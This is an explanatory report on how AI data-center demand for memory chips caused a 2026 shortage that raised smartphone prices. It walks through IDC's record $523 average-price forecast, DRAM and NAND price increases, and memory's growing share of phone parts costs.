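# Record smartphone prices in the 2026 AI memory shortage

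## What IDC forecast in February 2026

A worldwide shortage of memory chips, which phones, computers and other electronics use to store data, began in late 2025 as companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) bought a growing share of the supply. Phone makers had to pay far more for the rest. On February 26, 2026, the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) forecast that the shortage would raise the average smartphone price 14% that year, to a record $523, and cut shipments 12.9%, to about 1.1 billion phones.

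*Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast the largest drop ever, to the lowest annual total in more than a decade. Francisco Jeronimo, an IDC vice president, described a "tsunami-like shock" that started in the memory supply chain. Nabila Popal, who works on IDC's phone data, expected low-end makers to ship fewer phones because they would struggle to get enough memory and fewer people would buy at the higher prices.

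IDC expected memory prices to stabilize by mid-2027, meaning that they would stop rising but not return to their earlier level. A companion analysis published the same day, *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026), forecast that prices would keep rising in the second half of 2026, though more slowly, and would not return to 2025 levels within the forecast period. IDC expected phone shipments to grow by about 2% in 2027 and 5.2% in 2028. Compounded, those rates imply roughly 1.18 billion phones in 2028, about 7% below 2025.

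The forecast was a sharp cut from December, when *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025) predicted a 0.9% decline. A day after IDC, the rival research firm Counterpoint forecast a 12.4% fall, as Bloomberg's *IDC* (2026) reported. The agreement is some reassurance, though both firms were watching the same chip prices and phone makers. IDC later lowered its forecast again, to a 16.7% fall, in *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026).

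*Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (Lamba, 2026), a Reuters report, gave IDC's forecast as 1.12 billion phones, which is slightly too high. IDC (2026) counted 1,260.3 million phones in its preliminary results for 2025, and the forecast 12.9% decline would reduce that to 1,098 million, or about 1.1 billion.

### What IDC predicted for phone makers

Popal and Jeronimo expected companies that sell mainly cheap phones to suffer most. These companies earn little on each phone, so they have to raise prices when parts cost more, and their customers are the least able to pay. Popal wrote of "consolidation as smaller players exit" and called phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical". Jeronimo thought Apple and Samsung could emerge from the crisis with a larger share of the market. The companion analysis attributes this to buying power. Companies that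 can commit to large orders get memory at high but manageable prices, while small and regional makers have to compete for what is left.

IDC named two likely winners but did not name any company it expected to fail. "Exit" can mean that a maker closes down, sells itself to a rival, leaves a country, or drops its cheapest models and keeps selling the others. IDC also used the word in the last, milder sense when it expected many makers to "exit price points entirely". The Reuters version, in which smaller rivals "struggle or exit the market entirely", is a little stronger than IDC's wording.

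In its report on the forecast, Bloomberg named Xiaomi and Oppo as Chinese companies whose entry-level phones are the most exposed to memory costs. By IDC's count, Xiaomi shipped 165.3 million phones in 2025, the third most in the world, and Oppo shipped 102 million, the fifth most. The makers outside the top five, who include the smaller players, together shipped 400 million phones, or 31.7% of the total.

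This part of the forecast is harder to check than the totals because IDC did not say how many brands would exit or when. The prediction would fit either a further rise in Apple and Samsung's combined share, which was 39% in 2025, or the closure of a few brands little known outside one country.

### How IDC counts phones

IDC sells data and advice to technology companies, their business customers and investors. The February numbers came from its Worldwide Quarterly Mobile Phone Tracker, a database of past shipments and forecasts. Some phone makers don't publish how many phones they ship, so any worldwide total is partly an estimate. IDC's *Japan Quarterly Mobile Device Tracker* lists the tracker's sources as interviews with makers and sellers in each country, data feeds from distributors, import records, companies' financial reports, and information from component suppliers and contract manufacturers.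 Analysts then check the local, regional and worldwide numbers against one another. IDC combines the data in a proprietary system, and outsiders cannot rebuild a total from the inputs.

IDC's phone tracker covers only new phones, not refurbished ones. It credits phones to the company that sells them under its own brand, and groups all of a company's brands under the parent. Consolidation in which a parent company folds one of its brands into another therefore doesn't remove a company from IDC's ranking.

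A shipment is a delivery by the maker, after which the phone may sit in a warehouse for weeks. IDC's definitions for its phone tracker distinguish shipments from sales (IDC, 2025), and its personal computer tracker counts deliveries to "distribution channels or end users" (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). Shipments and sales can move in opposite directions, as in August 2025, when worldwide smartphone shipments fell 2% from a year earlier while sales to buyers rose 3%, according to TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Monthly Shipments (Sell In), Sales (Sell Through) and Inventory Variance* (2025). In Mobile World Live's *Smartphone analysts concur on slight Q1 gains*, Jeronimo said makers had rushed phones out ahead of US tariffs, which lifted first-quarter shipments above what consumer demand alone would have produced.

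IDC's analysts wrote that makers shipped heavily in late 2025 to get ahead of rising memory prices. Each phone shipped in late 2025 instead of early 2026 raises the 2025 total and lowers the 2026 total, so part of the forecast 12.9% decline comes from this shift in timing. That part is probably small, since shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were only 7.5 million higher than a year earlier.

### What the $523 measures

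In February, IDC expected smartphone revenue to slip by 0.5% in 2026 and shipments to fall by 12.9%. The average selling price is revenue divided by the number of phones shipped, so these figures imply a rise of about 14% (0.995 / 0.871 = 1.142). Working back from IDC's forecast average of $523 gives about $458 for the previous year.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1,260 million | about 1,100 million | −12.9% |
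| Average selling price | about $458 (calculated) | $523 | +14% |
| Revenue | about $577 billion (calculated) | about $574 billion (calculated) | −0.5% |

Buyers as a group would spend almost the same amount of money and get about 160 million fewer phones for it.

The average smartphone price depends heavily on the product mix, the proportions of cheap and expensive phones in the total. In early 2025, IDC (2025) expected Apple to take 45% of that year's market value with 19% of shipments. Those shares put Apple's average price at about 2.4 times the market average, and the average for all other makers at about two thirds of it. With a market average of $458, iPhones would average roughly $1,085 and other phones $310. The market average can rise when cheap models leave the market, even if the remaining models' prices stay the same, so a 14% rise in the average does not mean that any particular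 model costs 14% more.

The $523 average is a forecast for 2026 that IDC made two months into the year. IDC did not specify in the release whether the average reflects what shops charge or what manufacturers receive, though in its Japanese tracker it measures revenue as devices leave the factory. Different firms' averages are not interchangeable, so comparisons over time only work within one firm's series. Counterpoint's worldwide average first passed $400 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Average global smartphone prices cross $400 as revenues hit record high*, while IDC's figures imply an average of about $458 for all of 2025.

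Even within IDC's series, the record is in nominal dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. IDC's average phone price was $387 in 2012, according to Telecompetitor's *IDC* (2013), and had fallen to $313 by 2017, according to I-Connect007's *Worldwide Smartphone Volumes Will Remain Down in 2018 Before Returning to Growth* (2018). The forecast of $523 is 35% above the 2012 average, but US consumer prices rose by more than that between 2012 and early 2026. If IDC's method stayed comparable over those years, the average phone cost more in real terms in 2012, and the 2026 forecast is unusual for the size of its one-year increase.

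### The chips and their prices

A phone contains two main kinds of memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory, which holds whatever the phone is currently using. It stores each bit in a separate capacitor, according to the *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, a price service that belongs to the research firm TrendForce, and it loses its contents without power. NAND flash is the storage, which keeps photos, apps and files when the phone is off. Financial News (2026) reported TrendForce's estimates for a phone with 8 gigabytes of RAM, which is DRAM, and 256 gigabytes of storage, which is NAND flash.

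IDC expected phone makers to save on RAM and storage. A phone that came with 12 GB of RAM and 256 GB of storage a year earlier might now come with 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. The average selling price would not reflect that buyers were getting less for their money.

News reports often say "memory" when they mean only DRAM, as Reuters did in its story on the forecast. A cost figure for DRAM leaves out the storage chips. Phones use a low-power form of DRAM called LPDDR, with LPDDR4X in cheap models and LPDDR5X in newer ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, often stacked in eight or 12 layers, and sits beside the processors in AI data centers. *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) traces the shortage to memory makers' shift toward HBM.

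The same Bloomberg article by Mochizuki includes an estimate that DRAM could soon make up as much as 30% of a low-end phone's bill of materials, which is the total cost of its parts before assembly, marketing, tax and profit. This estimate and IDC's forecast come from separate sources. Mochizuki cites the research firm Counterpoint in that passage, and the trade magazine Insurance Journal reprinted the article on February 17, nine days before IDC published its $523 figure. Bloomberg reported on the IDC forecast in a different article on February 27.

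Phone makers mostly buy memory at contract prices, which a memory maker and a large customer agree for a specific amount of memory delivered over a set period. Smaller buyers, brokers and distributors trade from day to day at spot prices, but DRAMeXchange puts the spot market at only about 5% to 10% of DRAM output. Contract prices are confidential. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* explains that the service asks buyers and sellers what they agreed and publishes only a high, a low and an average, once a quarter for phone memory. The published figures exclude special deals with strategic customers, so the largest phone makers may well pay a different price.

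A manager at a laptop maker told Bloomberg that Samsung, one of the three big memory makers, had recently begun reviewing its supply contracts about every quarter instead of once a year. Customers could therefore face an increase about every three months, whereas a yearly contract could protect them from a short price spike.

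## How AI data centers raised the price of phone memory

The shortage began with spending on data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $217 billion in 2024 and about $360 billion in 2025, and in February Mochizuki gave an estimate of $650 billion for 2026. By October the four companies' plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

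Some of the major cloud companies' capital spending pays for higher memory prices. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that this spending would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, memory would account for 93 of the 198 spent in 2026 and 202 of the 297 spent in 2027. Memory would therefore absorb the entire 2027 increase, and spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. TrendForce attributes the growth partly to higher contract prices, so the number of chips data centers buy is growing more slowly than the amount they spend on them.

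### Memory in an AI server

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, sells a rack called the NVL72 that holds 72 of its Blackwell processors and 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for about a thousand high-end phones, according to Mochizuki. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) projected that phones would average 8.5 gigabytes of DRAM in 2026, so one rack has as much memory as nearly 1,600 average phones.

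The 13.4 terabytes is all HBM, about 186 gigabytes for each AI processor. The rack also contains LPDDR5X, a type of memory used in phones, which Nvidia puts beside the general-purpose chip that serves each pair of AI processors. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), an essay from the investment firm Contrary, gives a figure of 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X for each board with two AI processors. An NVL72 has 36 such boards, so it contains about 17.3 terabytes of LPDDR5X, as much DRAM as 2,000 average phones.

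Burch estimates that a data center complex drawing 10 gigawatts, the planned size of OpenAI's Stargate project, would need about 3 million of these boards. They would hold 1.44 billion gigabytes of LPDDR5X, or about 15% of the DRAM in a year's phones, based on IDC's February forecast of 1.1 billion phones. A complex that large takes years to build, so it would buy only part of that memory each year. Even so, the servers compete with phones for finished LPDDR as well as for factory space.

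AI also raised demand for ordinary servers. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) describes general-purpose servers as the main memory platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use conventional processors alongside AI chips. Counterpoint considered DRAM for these servers the main cause of the price rise in early 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). The price of a 64-gigabyte server module rose from $450 in the last quarter of 2025 to more than $900 in the first quarter of 2026.

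### How HBM takes wafers from phone memory

Memory makers print chips on silicon wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number of wafers each month. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. TrendForce estimated that HBM would take 23% of DRAM wafer output in 2026, up from 19% in 2025, as Mochizuki reported. If the total number of wafers had stayed the same, that would have left about 5% fewer for all other DRAM.

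HBM needs more wafer area than ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. Vertical connections through the silicon take up room on each chip, and Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* puts an HBM chip at 35% to 45% larger than a comparable DRAM chip. Stacking also wastes chips because one bad chip can spoil the whole stack. Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell processors, needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the standard DRAM for computers, to produce the same number of bits. Burch's estimates for the Nvidia board imply a lower ratio, about 1.9 to 1 against LPDDR5X. At Micron's ratio, the 23% of wafers that HBM would use in 2026 would supply only about 9% of the bits.

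IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) called wafer allocation "a zero-sum game" in which each wafer for HBM is one denied to a mid-range phone or a laptop. In the same analysis, however, IDC expected total DRAM supply to grow 16% in 2026 and NAND supply 17%, both below the historical norm. The shortage came from demand growing faster than supply, and HBM accounts for only part of that demand.

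By the end of 2025, operating margins on DRAM had reached the 60% range and conventional DRAM had become more profitable than HBM for the first time, according to Counterpoint's figures in GamesBeat. That gave memory makers a reason to keep wafers for conventional DRAM, but the benefit went mainly to server buyers, who paid better than phone makers. According to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, which carries a TrendForce forecast, suppliers are prioritizing server DRAM because of its "superior profitability".

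Storage chips became scarce partly because memory makers were converting some NAND flash production lines to DRAM, even though orders for NAND in early 2026 far exceeded what factories could make, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). Phone storage also shares production capacity with data center drives, which earn much higher margins. EMSNow reported that this left phone storage and similar chips with the tightest supply of any NAND product in the second quarter.

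Cheap phones had a separate supply problem that began earlier. In July 2025, TrendForce warned in *Tightening of LPDDR4X Supply Drives Up Prices* that the Korean and US memory makers would sharply reduce or stop production of LPDDR4X in 2025 and 2026. Micron had told customers in June that it would stop shipping LPDDR4 within six to nine months, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. Reuters partly attributed the shift away from older chips to low-priced Chinese competition, which pushed Samsung and SK Hynix toward higher-margin products. Many phone processors could not use the newer LPDDR5X, so makers of cheap phones often had to adopt a new processor before they could switch.

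### Why a small shortage multiplied prices

In February the brokerage GF Securities estimated that DRAM supply fell short of demand by 4% and NAND supply by 3%. Prices rose many times more than that. The standard approximation in economics for the effect of a shortage on price is:

price change ≈ gap ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. A higher price reduces a shortage because makers produce more and buyers take less. When neither can respond much, the price has to rise a long way before supply matches demand.

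Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% price rise increases the supply of DRAM by 0.01% and reduces demand by 0.03%. Each 1% rise then narrows the gap between supply and demand by 0.04 percentage points, so closing a 4% gap requires the price to double (4% ÷ 0.04 = 100%).

Low values are plausible in the short run because a new memory factory takes at least two years to build and a phone cannot work without memory. In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta offered to buy as much memory as Micron could deliver, whatever the price, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Buyers who accept any price don't cut their orders when prices rise, so other buyers have to absorb the shortage. By late 2026, IDC estimated that multiyear agreements and committed AI orders covered about half of available memory capacity, according to *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan,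 2026). If that half is fixed, a shortage of 4% across the whole market becomes 8% for the buyers who share the rest.

The formula gives only an order of magnitude. It treats the response to price as a straight line, which is reasonable for small changes but not for a doubling. If the elasticities stay the same at every price, the example gives a rise of 167% instead of 100%. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the demand elasticity from 0.03 to 0.07 cuts the formula's result from 100% to 50%. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because GF's estimate did not count the extra chips that companies with low stocks would want to buy. Rising prices can temporarily widen the gap if buyers rush to order before the next increase.

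### How phone makers secure their supply

Large phone makers usually reserve a volume of memory in a long-term agreement and settle the price each quarter. By May 2026, TrendForce expected that brands might struggle to buy all the memory they had agreed to buy at the end of 2025, because high prices were making them build fewer phones.

According to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026), phone brands with 12 to 14 weeks of memory in stock were still trying to buy the volumes they had agreed to, so that suppliers would give them priority in 2027. Phone makers therefore kept buying memory they did not urgently need, which helped keep prices up while phone demand weakened.

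US phone brands benefited from negotiating earlier than Chinese brands. They settled most of their contracts for the first quarter of 2026 from late 2025 onward, while Chinese brands were still finishing their contracts for the previous quarter and expected to make progress only toward the end of February. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 1Q26* (2026) adds that product profitability had become the decisive factor in who got supply. It also lists "additional price increases for US brands to narrow differences", so settling early did not fully protect them from the price rises.

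Apple and Samsung's cash reserves and long-term supply agreements let them secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead, according to IDC's December 2025 analysis. Samsung also makes memory. In November 2026, the Korean newspaper Maeil Business reported that Apple was close to a multiyear DRAM agreement with Samsung that would start in 2027 (cited in EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

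Small phone makers have little to offer suppliers, and many of their orders are for older, low-margin chips. Some suppliers began to demand prepayment or faster payment, which a small company may not have the cash for. The chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs controllers for storage chips, said in February 2026 that at least one supplier wanted three years of payments up front. A maker without an allocation has to buy from traders. One trader in Shenzhen told Reuters that distributors' quotes, which used to last a month, now expired daily or even hourly.

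Paying more does not always get phone makers the memory they need. China Daily (2026) quoted Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the phone processor company Qualcomm, as saying, "The issue is just availability." Amon expected the supply of memory to determine how many phones the industry could make.

Long-term agreements can also limit the price. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's research, explains that some server memory contracts keep the price within an agreed range, so those buyers' prices rose less than the market average in the fourth quarter.

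### Memory prices quarter by quarter

DRAM prices began rising faster in the last quarter of 2025. Contract prices for conventional DRAM, which is all DRAM except HBM, rose 45% to 50% that quarter, according to TrendForce data in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

Estimates of how much phone DRAM prices rose in the first quarter of 2026 differ widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that phone DRAM prices rose by more than 50% and phone NAND prices by more than 90%. TrendForce expected prices for both LPDDR4X and LPDDR5X, two types of phone DRAM, to rise by about 90%, the steepest increases in their history. Counterpoint's DRAM figure is a minimum, and the two firms may have sampled different buyers in a quarter when US and Chinese brands settled their prices at different times.

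Baburajan's report cites IDC figures for second-quarter price increases of 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND. TrendForce again gave higher figures for phone DRAM, with increases of at least 70% to 75% for LPDDR4X and of 78% to 83% for LPDDR5X. Samsung raised its prices sharply in one step, while SK Hynix made smaller, more gradual increases.

The rise in phone DRAM prices slowed to a projected 8% to 13% in the third quarter. According to TrendForce, phone brands accepted suppliers' quotes almost unconditionally in the first half of the year, but the third quarter was a "tug of war". Samsung, whose prices were already high, sought increases of around 5%, while SK Hynix and the Chinese maker CXMT tried to catch up. DRAMeXchange forecast that NAND prices would rise 10% to 15%.

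The total rise in the table is calculated from the lower and higher estimates, using the midpoint of each range. The late-2025 figure covers all conventional DRAM and appears in both DRAM columns.

| Quarter | DRAM, lower estimates | LPDDR5X, higher estimates | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | 45–50% | not included |
| January–March 2026 | over 50% | about 90% | over 90% |
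| April–June 2026 | 47% | 78–83% | 63% |
| July–September 2026 | 8–13% | 8–13% | 10–15% |
| Total rise (calculated) | about 260% | about 460% | about 250% in three quarters |

In October, Nabila Popal of IDC said in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that memory costs had risen "approximately 350% since last year", or to about 4.5 times their earlier level. This figure is plausible because it falls between the two DRAM totals in the table, 3.6 and 5.6 times the earlier price, but the quarterly data cannot confirm it precisely.

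TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint's finding that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. Dividing revenue by shipments gives an average price about 350% higher. This is closer to IDC's figure than would be expected, because Counterpoint's revenue covers every kind of DRAM, while IDC was describing what phone makers pay for memory.

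Forecasts for the fourth quarter differ. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 10% to 15% and NAND prices 15% to 20% (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026), while IDC expected memory prices to rise 20% to 30%. TrendForce has been too low before. It first forecast a rise of 8% to 13% for conventional DRAM in the last quarter of 2025 and raised that to 18% to 23% in late October (TrendForce, 2025), but the result was more than twice as high. The lower range has some support this time, because *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported at the end of October that DRAM price growth had slowed sharply. IDC's forecast is about a month newer.

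TrendForce expected phone DRAM prices to rise less in the fourth quarter than in the third, which suggests an increase below about 10%, though its published summary gives no separate figure. Phone makers had used up their cheap stock by then and were building fewer phones. They also met most of their storage needs from existing stock, so negotiations over phone NAND did little more than confirm a price for small orders, according to 蘇's report.

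TrendForce has forecast 2027 prices for general-purpose DRAM but not specifically for LPDDR. It expects rises of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Compounded, that is a rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

### Other explanations for the shortage

When AI demand rose, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had recently cut production after prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023. ICT Business' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* attributes the shortage of phone DRAM to "prolonged under-investment" after the pandemic boom and to the shift toward AI.

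The production cuts are a weak explanation, because the market was still well supplied a year before prices rose sharply. DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, according to TrendForce's estimates in the Reuters report. Their stock fell to three to eight weeks by July 2025 and to two to four weeks by October. Low investment better explains the later shortage, since factories that nobody had started building in 2023 could not produce chips in 2025.

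Panic buying made the shortage worse. A seller in Beijing told Reuters that she had hoarded 20,000 memory products, hoping prices would rise, and Tokyo shops limited how many each customer could buy. Professional buyers stocked up on a much larger scale. Two extra weeks of stock add about 4% to a company's purchases for the year, so if every buyer had added that much in 2026, the extra demand would have matched the entire gap GF Securities estimated.

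Phone makers had enough memory in stock by the third quarter, about three months' worth, but their contract prices still rose. Stockpiling should push prices down once buyers have enough and stop ordering. TrendForce attributes the continued increase to suppliers moving more capacity to servers and HBM. In September, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) forecast that phone DRAM prices would plateau at a high level by the end of the year, with supply still tight in 2027. Panic buying probably explains some of the speed of the increase, but less of why prices stayed high.

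Another possibility is that memory makers are holding back supply on purpose. They have clearly benefited, and one executive told Reuters that makers were wary of building too much capacity in case demand faded. DRAMeXchange mentioned "disciplined production cuts" by leading makers in DRAM used in televisions and similar products. Han reported that manufacturers were still restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Total DRAM output is unlikely to fall that far while servers are short of it, so the estimate more likely describes the supply left for customers without priority.

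Most of this evidence fits a shift in production to server memory just as well as it fits deliberate restraint. A maker that replaces a television memory line with a server memory line produces less television memory but leaves no capacity idle. High margins do not settle the question, because a factory running at full capacity also earns them during a shortage. Evidence of idle production lines or of an agreement among makers to limit output would count strongly in favor of deliberate restraint. Makers' caution about building new factories is better documented, and it prolongs a shortage even if each company decides alone.

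In October 2025, OpenAI signed initial deals with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year. Burch calculates that the complete Stargate complex would need only about 3 million wafers. Burch suggests, as a hypothetical, that OpenAI may be cornering the supply so that people cannot run capable AI models on their own devices, but allows that it may simply be reserving memory for later growth.

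The timing is a problem for the stronger version, because the 900,000 wafers a month are a target for 2029. The target equals about 70% of the combined capacity that Burch gives for Samsung and SK Hynix in early 2026, and OpenAI could not have been taking that many wafers in 2026. The announcement may still have raised prices, because every other buyer learned from it that a large part of future supply might already be committed. The size of the order shows that OpenAI wants far more memory than one complex would use, but it doesn't show the motive.

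### When more memory could arrive

Reuters reported in December 2025 that new factories for conventional memory will not start production until 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix expects to open part of a large new site in February 2027, according to Burch. TrendForce expects no meaningful expansion of NAND capacity until late 2027 or 2028, according to EMSNow. New factories also take time to equip and bring to full output, which is consistent with IDC's view that meaningful relief is unlikely before the second half of 2028.

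More factories will not necessarily produce more phone memory. When Reuters asked about their new plants, neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had said how much of the capacity would go to HBM and how much to conventional chips. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March 2026 that the shortage would last until 2030. His company profits when customers believe this and sign long contracts, but it also sees their orders before anyone else does.

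The NAND shortage may ease sooner than the DRAM shortage. In the title of a July 2026 report, TrendForce described 2027 as a year of "DRAM Structural Tightness and NAND Flash Oversupply". That would help phone makers with storage costs, but working memory would remain expensive.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a partly state-owned Chinese company, is the most likely source of additional phone DRAM outside the three big makers. It makes LPDDR4X and LPDDR5X. Its share of the world DRAM market grew from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% by September 2026. CXMT was processing about 240,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. It plans new factories in Hefei and Shanghai that would each add 100,000, together raising its capacity by more than 80%.

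So far CXMT has not used this growth to undercut its rivals. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, reached 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). In the third quarter, the company was trying to raise its phone DRAM prices faster than Samsung. CXMT has also started making small quantities of HBM, which will compete for its wafers as it does at the Korean companies. American restrictions also limit its market. A 2022 law bars the US government from buying its chips, and in June 2026 the Defense Department added it to a list of companies with links to the Chinese military.

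Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes NAND flash in Wuhan, was also increasing production in 2025, although the US had put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022. Export controls have also slowed Chinese expansion indirectly. Korean memory makers used to sell their old equipment when they upgraded a factory, and some of it went to cheaper producers. Burch reports that they began storing working machines instead because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached China. Most of China's planned new memory capacity should be available within two years, according to EconoTimes, which would mean by late 2028.

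## Memory's share of the cost of making a phone

Higher memory prices raise a phone's bill of materials, the total cost of its parts. DRAM alone could soon make up 30% of that bill for a low-end phone, according to an estimate in Mochizuki's article. Its share was 10% in early 2025.

DRAM's price has to more than triple before its share of the bill can triple, because expensive DRAM also makes the whole bill larger. Suppose DRAM starts at a share s of the bill, its price rises to k times the old one, and every other part costs the same as before. If the old bill was 1, the DRAM cost s and the other parts cost 1 − s. The DRAM now costs sk, the new bill is 1 − s + sk, and

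new share = sk ÷ (1 − s + sk)

For DRAM's share of a phone's parts cost to rise from 10% to 30%, its price has to rise to about 3.9 times what it was, if the other parts cost the same. In a phone with $100 of parts, DRAM would go from $10 to $39 and the other parts would still cost $90, so the total would rise 29% to $129. If the price of DRAM had only tripled, its share would have reached 25%.

In practice, phone makers change how much memory they put in a phone, and the prices of other parts change too. A k calculated from two shares therefore measures how much faster the cost of memory grew than the cost of everything else.

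### Cheap, mid-range and flagship phones

In March, Counterpoint Research published estimates that cover DRAM and NAND flash together and specify how much of each the phone contains. Counterpoint sorts phones by wholesale price, the price a shop or distributor pays. The low-end phone in its estimates uses eMMC, an older and slower kind of flash storage than the UFS in the more expensive phones.

| Phone (wholesale price) | DRAM and storage | Memory's share, January–March 2026 | Memory's share, April–June 2026 (forecast) |
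|---|---|---|---|
| Low-end (under $200) | 6 GB LPDDR4X, 128 GB eMMC | 43% | 54% |
| Mid-range ($400–600) | 8 GB LPDDR5X, 256 GB UFS 4.0 | 25% (DRAM 14%, NAND 11%) | 36% (DRAM 20%, NAND 16%) |
| Flagship (over $800) | 16 GB LPDDR5X, 512 GB UFS 4.1 | not given | 41% (DRAM 23%, NAND 18%) |

The 54% comes from a chart of Counterpoint's March estimates in the Korea Herald, printed by Moon (2026), in *How bad is the memory crunch?*

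Counterpoint also estimated that the low-end phone's bill rose 25% in the first quarter, assuming that other parts stayed at the same price. If the bill was $100 at the end of 2025, it rose to $125, and memory's 43% share was $53.75. The other parts cost $71.25 in both quarters, so memory had cost $28.75 at the end of 2025. Its cost therefore rose 87% in one quarter, which fits Counterpoint's price data for the quarter.

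Memory makes up 41% of the flagship's cost, close to the low-end figures. Counterpoint's flagship has nearly three times as much DRAM as the low-end phone and four times as much storage, so memory is a large part of the cost even with an expensive screen and cameras. Many expensive phones have less memory than this flagship. In December 2025, IDC expected the top models of 2026 to stay at 12 GB of DRAM, and it put memory at 10% to 15% of a flagship's bill of materials and 15% to 20% of a mid-range phone's.

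Apple's phones started near the bottom of that range. Memory made up about 8% of the component cost of the iPhone 12 Pro Max in 2020 and roughly 10% in the iPhone 17 Pro Max in September 2025, according to DW's *AI-fueled chip shortage drives up smartphone prices* (2026). Counterpoint's analysts thought in February that the share could reach 20%, which would require memory to cost 2.25 times as much as before. If memory cost Apple four times as much, the share would be about 31%, but its long-term supply agreements may have kept the increase smaller than that.

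By July, Counterpoint Research had estimated in *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) that the bill of materials in the second quarter was 70% higher than a year earlier for low-end phones, 52% higher for mid-range phones and nearly 50% higher for premium ones. In December, the firm had expected much smaller increases. According to Circuits Assembly's *2026 smartphone shipments cut as memory shortages drive costs higher*, it estimated then that DRAM had already added about 25% to the bill for low-end phones, 15% for mid-range phones and 10% for high-end phones, and that costs would rise another 10% to 15% by mid-2026. Together, these increases come to at most 44% for a low-end phone.

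Counterpoint's March forecast that flagships' bills would rise by $100 to $150 by the second quarter also looks low. If $150 were a 50% increase, the earlier bill would have been only $300, which is low for a phone with a wholesale price above $800. Either Counterpoint measured the increase from a later starting point, or memory costs rose faster than it expected. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The mid-range shares in the March table imply a 69% rise in memory prices in the second quarter, and Counterpoint later put the rise at more than 80%.

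Phones with a lot of storage have the largest dollar increases in the cost of parts. Counterpoint estimated in July that the parts for a 1-terabyte iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than those for the equivalent iPhone 17 Pro Max.

### Why later estimates run from 54% to over 65%

During 2026, research firms published several estimates of memory's share of the cost of making a cheap phone, and news reports often presented them together as if they measured the same thing. Two of the higher estimates come from Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%*. IDC's estimate is in *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026).

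| Source | Parts counted | Phones | Period | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki | DRAM only | low-end | "soon", as of February 2026 | up to 30% |
| Counterpoint Research | DRAM and NAND | under $200 wholesale | January–March 2026 | 43% |
| Moon, citing Counterpoint | DRAM and NAND | typical low-end | April–June 2026 | 54% |
| Omdia | DRAM and NAND | under $400 | January–March 2026 | nearly 60% |
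| Omdia | DRAM and NAND | under $99 | January–March 2026 | over 64% |
| Popal and colleagues | memory | "low end" | mid-2026 | over 65% |

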